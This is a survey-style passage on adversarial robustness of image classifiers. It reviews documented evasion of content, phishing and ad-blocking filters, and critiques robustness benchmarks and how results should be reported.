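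## What changes do attackers of deployed systems make?

A certificate or robustness test covers only the perturbation set that its designers chose, so its value for a deployed system depends on what attackers of that system do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for attackers who would keep to a norm ball. Well over fifty recent papers had assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may make only a small norm-bounded change to it. Few of those papers discussed a real system that such an attacker would target.

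### What the attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what the final input must preserve and by who picks the starting point.

| What the input must do | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look identical to the original | given | none found |
| Keep the original's content | given | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Look like a genuine input | attacker's choice | a banned person in disguise walking past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
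| Carry a certain content or function | attacker's choice | spam, malware |
| Nothing in particular | attacker's choice | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The norm ball most closely matches the first row, for which they found no convincing example. People watching a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a shaky recording of a television screen. Other attackers do benefit from subtle changes, which may go unnoticed for longer. But if a subtle change fails, they can make a larger one or start from a different image.

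Rotations, stAdv and recolouring belong in the second row. The digits generated by Song and colleagues belong in the fourth row, because an attacker who needs a 4 can use any image that people read as a 4.

Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether attackers had easier ways to reach their goals in the scenarios that defence papers used as motivation. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. If a traffic camera misreads a number plate, a person reviews the photograph, so the driver would prefer a trick that also fools the reviewer. Specially printed glasses may fool a face-recognition system, but a good disguise also fools a human guard.

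These arguments depend on how much effort and money each attack takes, but nobody measured either. The stop sign example is less decisive than it looks, because a fallen sign affects every driver and somebody will soon report it, while a subtly altered one could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only the background, leaving each digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged. Accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across each image, which requires no knowledge of the network, and typically found an error within six attempts. A line can occasionally turn one digit into another, a problem the background attack avoids.

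### Evasive images on social media

People who advertise pornography or gambling sites need to get explicit pictures past a platform's filter without making them unattractive to viewers. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4.04 million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. Their detector looks for contact details, locates each person in the image and examines each one separately, since the advertiser has to leave some of the content recognizable. It found 4,353 explicit advertisements that at least one of four widely used filters missed, and 35.6 percent of these got past all four.

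The advertisers added noise to 48.9 percent of these images, covered parts of 34.8 percent, rotated 24.9 percent and blurred 19.0 percent. Rotation is therefore common in practice as well as in the laboratory. Colour changes, the basis of several published attacks, appeared in only 3.7 percent of the images. Nearly a fifth of the images combined three or more techniques.

Yuan and colleagues also searched for images that evaded all four filters through barely visible changes, and found none. To check that their detector could have caught such images, they made 200 of them using Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack against a filter Yahoo had published. Yahoo's filter missed all 200, and the detector caught 196. This check makes the negative result much more convincing, though it covers only one attack on one filter.

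The study is less informative about other platforms. Strict Chinese rules on explicit content give advertisers there more reason to disguise their pictures, and a small check of 80,000 Twitter images found six examples. The detector also ignores any image without contact details, so it could not find people who evade filters for reasons other than advertising.

### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. It has to look right to a hurried visitor, so some detectors compare its logo and layout with those of known brands. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied a commercial detector of this kind in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 that it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until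 they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion.

The phishers used simple tactics. They restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20, and stretched it on 11. On other pages, they left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these attackers probably did not compute gradients, but they acknowledge that nobody can establish this from the page alone. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only pages for which the detector gave low-confidence results. A fully successful attack would have made the detector accept the page with high confidence, so the sample would have excluded it. The study is good evidence of which tactics are common, but much weaker evidence that optimised attacks are absent.

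In a later study of far more pages, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 451,514 phishing pages from addresses reported to an industry clearing house between 2021 and 2023. They retrained seven detectors from the research literature and inspected 1,000 failures for each of six. For the four that match logos, visible differences from the real brand accounted for 35.1 to 76.0 percent of failures. Not all of these differences were deliberate evasion, since in up to 19.4 percent of a detector's failures the page showed an outdated logo that a better reference list would have covered.

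In the remaining failures, the logo looked like the real one. Many of these pages scored just below the detection threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may have adjusted them to do so. But ordinary variation would produce the same pattern, because a close copy that scores below the threshold will usually be only slightly below it.

They also altered the logos of 110 brands themselves and placed them on pages with look-alike web addresses. The detector Phishpedia flagged 67.7 percent of pages with the original logo, 58.7 percent with faint perturbations, 53.0 percent with visible changes and 11.4 percent with the logo removed. They tested the same perturbed images on every detector, so an attack tailored to Phishpedia might have lowered its detection rate further.

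### The system around the classifier

Attackers of a deployed system rarely face the classifier alone. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are parts of larger pipelines. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer on Facebook must get past checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before a classifier examines the picture. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, and the same upload may get different responses at different times.

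Some attacks depend on the target's answers to repeated queries. STBA used up to 10,000 queries per image and the Adversarial Scenario Attack used up to 100, and both assume that the target returns its scores. Few platforms would give an uploader that much information.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest, entrants could query seven phishing detectors as often as they liked, and had to change the code of ten pages without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they waited to see what their rivals did. The third-place entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

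### Ad blockers

Ad blocking comes closer than any of these cases to the attacker missing from the first row of the table. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a direct counterexample to Gilmer and colleagues' argument. A website owner wants to show a particular ad, cannot keep swapping it for others until one gets through, and does not want visitors to notice anything odd. The owner also has white-box access, because the ad blocker runs on the visitor's computer and anyone can download and study it.

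Tramèr and colleagues built attacks on seven visual ad detectors and fooled all of them. In one attack, a website covers the whole page with a nearly transparent pattern. The pattern hid every advertisement on 20 test pages from a detector modelled on Sentinel, a project of the company behind Adblock Plus. In another, a Facebook user posts an altered picture that makes the ad blocker hide another user's post.

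Even an attacker who must avoid being noticed doesn't have to stay inside a norm ball. One of the seven detectors recognises the small logo that marks many advertisements by comparing a coarse summary of the image with a stored one. Small pixel changes barely affect that summary, so the detector is robust in the usual sense. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo file, which shifts the logo slightly but leaves the displayed advertisement looking the same.

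They made all of these images themselves. The contest they observed between websites and ad blockers took place in the code of web pages. Facebook, for example, kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label so that blockers could not find the word. At the time, most ad blockers relied on lists of addresses and code patterns, so websites had little reason to attack an image classifier. Websites could plausibly use imperceptible changes to evade ad blockers, but there is no evidence that anyone has.

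### What goes unrecorded

Public records of evasion are sparse. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022 and found that, of more than 1,600 reports, two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Victims can report only the attacks they notice. The studies of social media and phishing also miss unnoticed attacks, because an evasive image entered the data only if another detector, an analyst or a member of the public caught it.

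More elaborate attacks appear in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews several of its cases. In one, the attackers trained a copy of a detector made by the security company Proofpoint, then used white-box methods on the copy to find inputs that evaded the original. But the catalogue mixes incidents with exercises by security researchers, such as a test that Kaspersky ran on its own malware detector, so it is better evidence of what skilled people can do than of what criminals do. According to the review, attackers tend to begin by finding a way to query the model without limit.

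Recent statements that real attackers avoid gradients add little new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, repeats the claim but bases it on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues.

Past behaviour is also an unreliable guide to future attacks because attackers choose the easiest method that works against current filters. If platforms train their filters on blurred and rotated pictures, advertisers will probably try something else. New tools have also changed which methods are easy. AI agents can now write and run attack code, and image editors that follow plain-language instructions let people without technical skill make large, natural-looking changes. The samples from 2018 and 2022 don't show how attackers use these tools.

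### The case for keeping norm balls

Most attackers who can blur or crop an image file can also change each pixel slightly. If $B$ is the norm ball and $S$ is everything such an attacker may do, then

$$B\subseteq S\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy on } S\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy on } B.$$

A model with 20 percent robust accuracy in the ball therefore cannot exceed 20 percent against the wider set, provided the attacker knows as much about the model in both cases. This makes the norm ball a useful minimal test, but passing it doesn't show that a model is robust to the rest of $S$. For example, the MNIST network that lost all its accuracy to background changes had held up well against many researchers' attacks inside the ball.

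Norm-bounded tests usually give the attacker the network's parameters. A spammer who sees only that an upload disappeared may never find a perturbation that fools the network, so a model that fails the test could still resist that spammer, unless images made to fool a substitute model also fool the deployed one.

Training a model to pass the test can also help attackers. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit unaltered images and hope for a mistake, and defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this easier. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with the others about how much the number of these mistakes matters. He thinks defenders should care more about whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it on other models. A single gradient step finds errors of this kind in most undefended networks, even though they make up a negligible share of all possible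 images.

He suggests choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will appear. Suppose a share $q$ of images comes from attackers. Adversarial training then gives higher overall accuracy if

$$q\times(\text{gain under attack})>(1-q)\times(\text{loss on ordinary images}).$$

For the ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, L-infinity training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 21.6 points and raised it under norm-bounded attack by 38.9 points. The training therefore raises overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than 36 percent of the images. Under the eight unforeseen attacks, the gain was 8.4 points, which raises the threshold to 72 percent. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the threshold was only 7.1 percent for a different defence that lowered ordinary accuracy less. These thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If one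 missed attack does as much damage as ten ordinary mistakes, the 36 percent threshold falls to about 5 percent.

Norm balls are also useful for research that doesn't involve an attacker. Goodfellow argues that small perturbations can reveal basic faults in neural networks, and his co-authors would like more of the work to be presented as machine learning and less as security. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment on human perception, for example, depended on networks trained on perturbations inside norm balls.

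## Why is robustness beyond norms hard to benchmark?

Norm balls make it easy to rank models. An evaluator fixes epsilon, runs AutoAttack and gets one number per model, without asking anyone what the attacked images show. Each of these steps is harder when attacks can also rotate images, displace pixels or generate new images.

### No common unit

A rotation of 10 degrees and a pixel change of 8/255 have no unit in common, and the obvious ways of comparing them give different answers. The rotation is easier to see. Anyone comparing the original and rotated images would notice the tilt, while participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study missed pixel changes of 8/255 more often than not. But the pixel change is more likely to alter the label people give the image. Hardly anyone would stop calling a tilted horse a horse, whereas attacks within 8/255 made Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers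 mislabel roughly an additional one in fifteen CIFAR-10 images.

In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues compare attacks by how hard they are to resist. They test each model on 180 attacks, made up of nine kinds at 20 strengths each. For each attack, they also train a small specialist network on that attack alone, and the model's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's. A model scores 80 if it reaches 40 percent accuracy where the specialist reaches 50 percent, or 20 percent accuracy under a harsher attack where the specialist reaches 25 percent.

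This puts displacement and recolouring on one scale, but the scores depend on how well the specialist was trained. A model with 38 percent accuracy under stAdv would score 71 relative to Laidlaw and colleagues' original stAdv-trained network, but 50 relative to the one they trained on larger displacements. Benchmark designers also have to choose the range of strengths for each attack, and Kang and colleagues found that uneven ranges can make one kind of training look better than it is.

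### Averages and worst cases

Suppose model A has 60 percent accuracy under a rotation attack and 10 percent under a recolouring attack, while model B has 35 percent under each. Both average 35 percent. If the attacker tries both attacks on every image and uses whichever works, A's accuracy is at most 10 percent, its accuracy under recolouring alone, and B's is at most 35 percent.

B may keep far less, though. Out of 100 test images, B might resist rotation only on images 1 to 35 and recolouring only on images 36 to 70. One attack or the other then fools it on every image, so it keeps nothing. If the ten images on which A resists recolouring are among the 60 on which it resists rotation, A keeps its full 10 percent and B is the worse model, even though B looked safer.

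In general, if a model has accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_n$ under $n$ attacks, its accuracy $a$ against an attacker who can choose among them for each image satisfies

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}a_k-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ a\ \le\ \min_k a_k.$$

With eight attacks, as in ImageNet-UA, a model can average up to 87.5 percent accuracy and still misclassify every image under at least one attack. Every model there scores well below that, so the lower limit on the share of images it classifies correctly under all eight attacks is zero. Only the results for each image would narrow the range of possible values.

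The right score depends on what the attacker knows and can do. An average over the attacks is appropriate if the defender expects them to be equally common and attackers to choose without knowing which will work. The lowest score on any single attack is appropriate if the attacker has to use one method on every image. If the attacker can try each image on the model first, the image-by-image score is appropriate, because it counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. This score is the robust accuracy over all the perturbation sets together, but it leaves out mixtures of attacks, such as those that further weakened Tramèr and Boneh's networks.

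Another weakness of averages is that adding an easily resisted attack raises them, while the image-by-image score can only fall or stay the same as the list of attacks grows. In MultiRobustBench, five of the nine kinds of attack limit a norm of the pixels or JPEG coefficients, and only two move pixels. A model can therefore do well on average even if it has little resistance to attacks that move pixels.

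Dai and colleagues rank models both by average score and by lowest score on any of the 180 attacks. The leader by average score, a Wide ResNet trained against three norms with extra data, scores 67.8. The leader by lowest score has only 3.3. Each score is a percentage of a specialist model's accuracy, so 3.3 means that some attack leaves the model at most 3.3 percent accurate, while random guessing would give 10 percent.

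Dai and colleagues conclude that robustness to the worst attack is a major open problem. They are right, but their worst-case score also has a flaw. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right 10 percent of the time under any attack, so it would score at least 10 and easily lead the worst-case ranking. The benchmark's rules exclude this program because its gradient is zero, but a less extreme model could still rise in the ranking by giving up accuracy on unaltered images. The top three models in the worst-case ranking are only about 72 percent accurate on those images, compared with 88.9 percent for the leader of the average-case ranking.

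MultiRobustBench also includes a stability constant, meant to identify models whose accuracy drops sharply when the attack changes slightly. Dai and colleagues pair each attack used in training with others of similar difficulty, judged by the specialists' error rates. They divide the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in difficulty and report the largest result. The constant becomes erratic when the difference in difficulty is very small. If accuracy differs by 19 points between two attacks whose difficulty differs by a hundredth of a point, the constant is 1,900, which is about the value for the model that ranks first on average.

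The constant is a maximum over pairs, and a model trained on more attacks has more pairs. Among the top three models on each ranking, the constant is 1.75 for the model trained on 0.55 percent of the attacks, and 4,947 and 5,823 for the two trained on 11.6 percent. The constant may therefore penalise broad training more than it measures stability.

### Attacks that defenders can prepare for

RobustBench avoids the problem of units by ranking models separately for each norm and budget. Of the 186 adversarially trained models that Bunzel counts there, 166 are ranked under L-infinity and 20 under L2. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and a random search that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as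 robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Any fixed list of attacks is incomplete, and once it is public, defenders can prepare for it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a "defence" in three lines of code, which adds random noise to the image, then reports a score of 1 for the top label and 0 for the other. It completely stops two published pixel attacks without making the underlying network more robust. The Boundary attack moves along the border between two labels, and the noise keeps shifting that border. SPSA estimates a gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images, and scores of exactly 0 or 1 give it almost nothing to compare. The defence does not work against the rotation attack, because that attack tries every setting on a grid.

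Croce and colleagues exclude such defences from RobustBench, which accepts no model that has zero gradients, uses randomness or runs an optimisation when it classifies an image. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable, and the leaderboard lists any lower accuracy that another attack has found. Dai and colleagues adopt the same exclusions. These exclusions make the scores more trustworthy, but they also keep out DiffPure and other randomised purifiers, which are among the main proposals for resisting attacks beyond norm balls.

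Attacks can also overfit to the defences they are tested on. Croce and colleagues note that researchers have tried new L-infinity attacks on the same two public defences so often that some attacks may work mainly on those. An earlier site, RobustML, had no fixed attacks and relied on volunteers to test each defence, but too few people volunteered.

Croce and colleagues also repeat Nicholas Carlini's criticisms that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged over attacks, used excessively large changes, and tested defences under threat models they had not been trained for. The last criticism would also apply to MultiRobustBench, but that benchmark is meant to run such tests.

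### Attacks that search badly

An attack that searches badly makes a model look robust, as happened in the first stAdv tests of DiffPure. AttackBench, described by Cinà and colleagues, therefore tests the attacks themselves. It runs 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same limit on passes through the network, and records the smallest successful change each attack finds for each image. It then compares each attack with the smallest change that any attack found for that image.

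This comparison showed the large gap between two libraries' versions of one attack. Cinà and colleagues often trace such gaps to small details, like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found implementations that crash or mishandle label numbers. A paper that names only the attack therefore omits implementation details that can substantially change its result.

Scionis and colleagues use the same smallest changes to evaluate defences. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest successful change that any attack in the set has found for image $x_i$, then

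$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,d(x_i)>\varepsilon\,]$$

is the estimated robust accuracy at every budget at once. They rank models by the area under this curve, so nobody has to choose one epsilon. More searching can only lower the curve, which saves work. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries per image already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model and stop.

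A model's robustness ranking depends heavily on the choice of norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first of 20 under L-infinity ranks 16th under L2, 14th under L1 and 13th under L0, which counts changed pixels.

Neither AttackBench nor these rankings cover changes outside L-p norms. Scionis and colleagues point out that others could extend their method because it needs only a distance for each image. For rotations, the distance could be the smallest angle that causes an error. The results would then include one curve in degrees and another in pixel values, and the problem of units would return. The standard also depends on the attacks used to set it. If they all miss the same errors, every model looks too robust, and readers can't tell from the scores. This risk is greater for displacement, where evaluators often rely on stAdv alone, than for L-infinity, where they have dozens of attacks to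 compare.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle, with no perturbation budget and no list of attacks. A defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain, and a single confident mistake defeated it.

The organisers required models to answer correctly on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary photographs, to stop them from always abstaining. A model could still abstain on every adversarial image. This rule suits a system that can hand doubtful cases to a person, but it is less suitable for a content filter, because an attacker could flood the reviewers with images on which the model abstains.

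Attackers would receive each defence's code and parameters, so they could adapt their methods to it. Half the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days, and the rest was for people who broke defences. New entries also had to withstand every adversarial image submitted before them.

At least three people would judge each image, and all of them had to be certain of the answer. The object had to be real, complete and unobstructed. Any doubt counted in the defender's favour, so a successful attack would have been hard to dispute. But the rules also excluded many everyday pictures, such as a bird half hidden by a branch, and the method would be hard to apply to tasks on which people often disagree, such as telling dog breeds apart.

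This design deals with most of the difficulties, but its result is very coarse. A defence that fails on one image in a million loses just like one that fails on half of them, so the contest could not have ranked the losers. A defence could also survive for 90 days because few skilled people had tried to win the prize.

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* announced the contest in September 2018. The organisers had already released the data and three fixed attacks for a warm-up, and wanted models to defeat those attacks before the main contest opened. The code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the following accuracies on bird-or-bicycle images, with each model allowed to abstain on a fifth of them.

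| Defence | Date | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The organisers then wrote that they were verifying the last entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of that notice dated April 2020. Both Ecosyste.ms and a later listing, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, date the last change to the code to 17 September 2020. The full contest apparently never opened, and there seems to be no public explanation. The perfect scores in the warm-up can't substitute for results from the full contest, because Brown and colleagues had expected defences to overfit to the warm-up's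 fixed attacks.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which about a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers chosen by the organisers. In the first two stages, a program multiplied each team's success rate by two measures of image quality, one based on FID and one on LPIPS. The organisers included the LPIPS term to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures they had found online.

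People judged the final, which used 5,000 new photographs. Five annotators saw each image that fooled the target beside its original. The image scored zero if most of them thought its meaning had changed, and otherwise scored up to one point for quality. Judging a team that fooled the target on 80 percent of the photographs therefore required 20,000 answers about meaning and another 20,000 about quality. The table gives the top five teams.

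| Team | Success rate, stage 2 | Program's score, stage 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv ranked fourth of these five by the program's score but second in the final. The organisers credit its image quality, but the winners' own account gives it a lower average quality than AdvRandom, 2.3 out of 5 compared with 2.85. Together with the final scores, those averages imply that GoodAdv fooled the target on about 92 percent of the photographs and AdvRandom on about 78 percent. GoodAdv seems to have come second because it fooled the target more often, even though its images looked worse.

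Although the attacks were supposed to be unrestricted, the winning team used changes bounded in the L-infinity norm. For each photograph, it tried limits from 4/255 up to 64/255 and stopped at the first one that left a separate group of networks with almost no confidence in the correct label. The scoring encouraged this approach because annotators compared each image with its original and rewarded similarity. An attack that repainted the background would have lost points for quality even if everyone could still name the object.

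The competition therefore provides weak evidence about the attacks it was meant to encourage. It also provides little evidence about defences, because the targets in the first two stages were ordinary networks protected only by padding and blurring.

### Random changes in place of attacks

Evaluators can avoid the problem of weak searches by not searching at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model's answer stays correct under a random change:

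$$\text{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

An evaluator can estimate this by drawing random changes and counting how many the model classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods this way, using 229 models and random noise of limited size. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.08 per colour value.

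| Training | No change | AutoAttack | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 76.2% |
| On noisy images | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% |

The ordinary network keeps 97.6 percent of its correct answers under random noise but none under an attack of similar size. A high probabilistic score therefore does not measure resistance to an attacker who can search for inputs that fool the network, though it may be the right measure for a camera with a noisy sensor.

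Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose. This conclusion depends on testing each network under noise only on images it classified correctly without noise, which leaves out the PGD-trained network's extra errors on unaltered images. Multiplying the noise results by accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough score over all test images. At a noise limit of 0.03, the network trained on noisy images then scores 93 percent, the ordinary one 93 percent and the PGD-trained one 84 percent. At 0.08, the scores are 86, 72 and 82 percent. Adversarial training scores highest only under heavier noise, with 80 percent against 66 at a limit of 0.12.

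Giving the same wrong answer under noise is not robustness, so Zhang and colleagues leave out the misclassified images. They could instead have kept those images in the total and counted them as failures.

The same measure would work for random rotations or displacements, which PRBench does not include. But someone would have to decide how likely each rotation or displacement is, and that choice would affect the score much as the choice of epsilon does now.

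### What a paper should report

A paper reporting a robustness result should first state the perturbation set precisely enough for someone else to test it, including the largest angle and shift, how the software fills the gaps at the border, and the limit on displacement in pixels. If the attack has no hard limit, as with stAdv, the paper should give a success rate and the measured size of the changes instead of a robust accuracy. It should also list the attacks used in training so that readers can tell which test attacks were unforeseen.

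For each attack, readers need the library and version, the loss, and the number of steps, restarts and queries. Accuracy over a range of attack strengths is more informative than accuracy at one, and it can reveal that the attack's search is failing, as it did with DINOv2. Readers also need to know whether the attack was adaptive and whether its gradients passed through every part of the defence, including any random or cleaning steps. An attack that needs no gradients is a useful check on this.

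Researchers also have to show that the labels are still correct for images outside the norm ball, and sometimes for those inside it. To do this, they need to ask people to name the object in each image, then report the exact question, how many people answered, how often they agreed, and how well they did on unaltered images.

A benchmark should report accuracy under each attack and accuracy when the attacker may choose the best attack for each image, both counted over all test images. It should also report ordinary accuracy for the defended network and for an undefended network of the same design. Bunzel found that the ordinary accuracy of adversarially trained models on RobustBench averages 3.5 to 17.5 points below that of undefended ones, depending on the ranking, though for about half of the models he had to use a similar design instead of the same one. The number of test images also matters,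 since with 1,000 of them an accuracy near 50 percent is uncertain by about three points either way.

Results are much easier to correct later if authors publish the outcome for every image under every attack. Someone who invents a new attack then needs to run only that attack, and only on the images on which all the earlier attacks failed.
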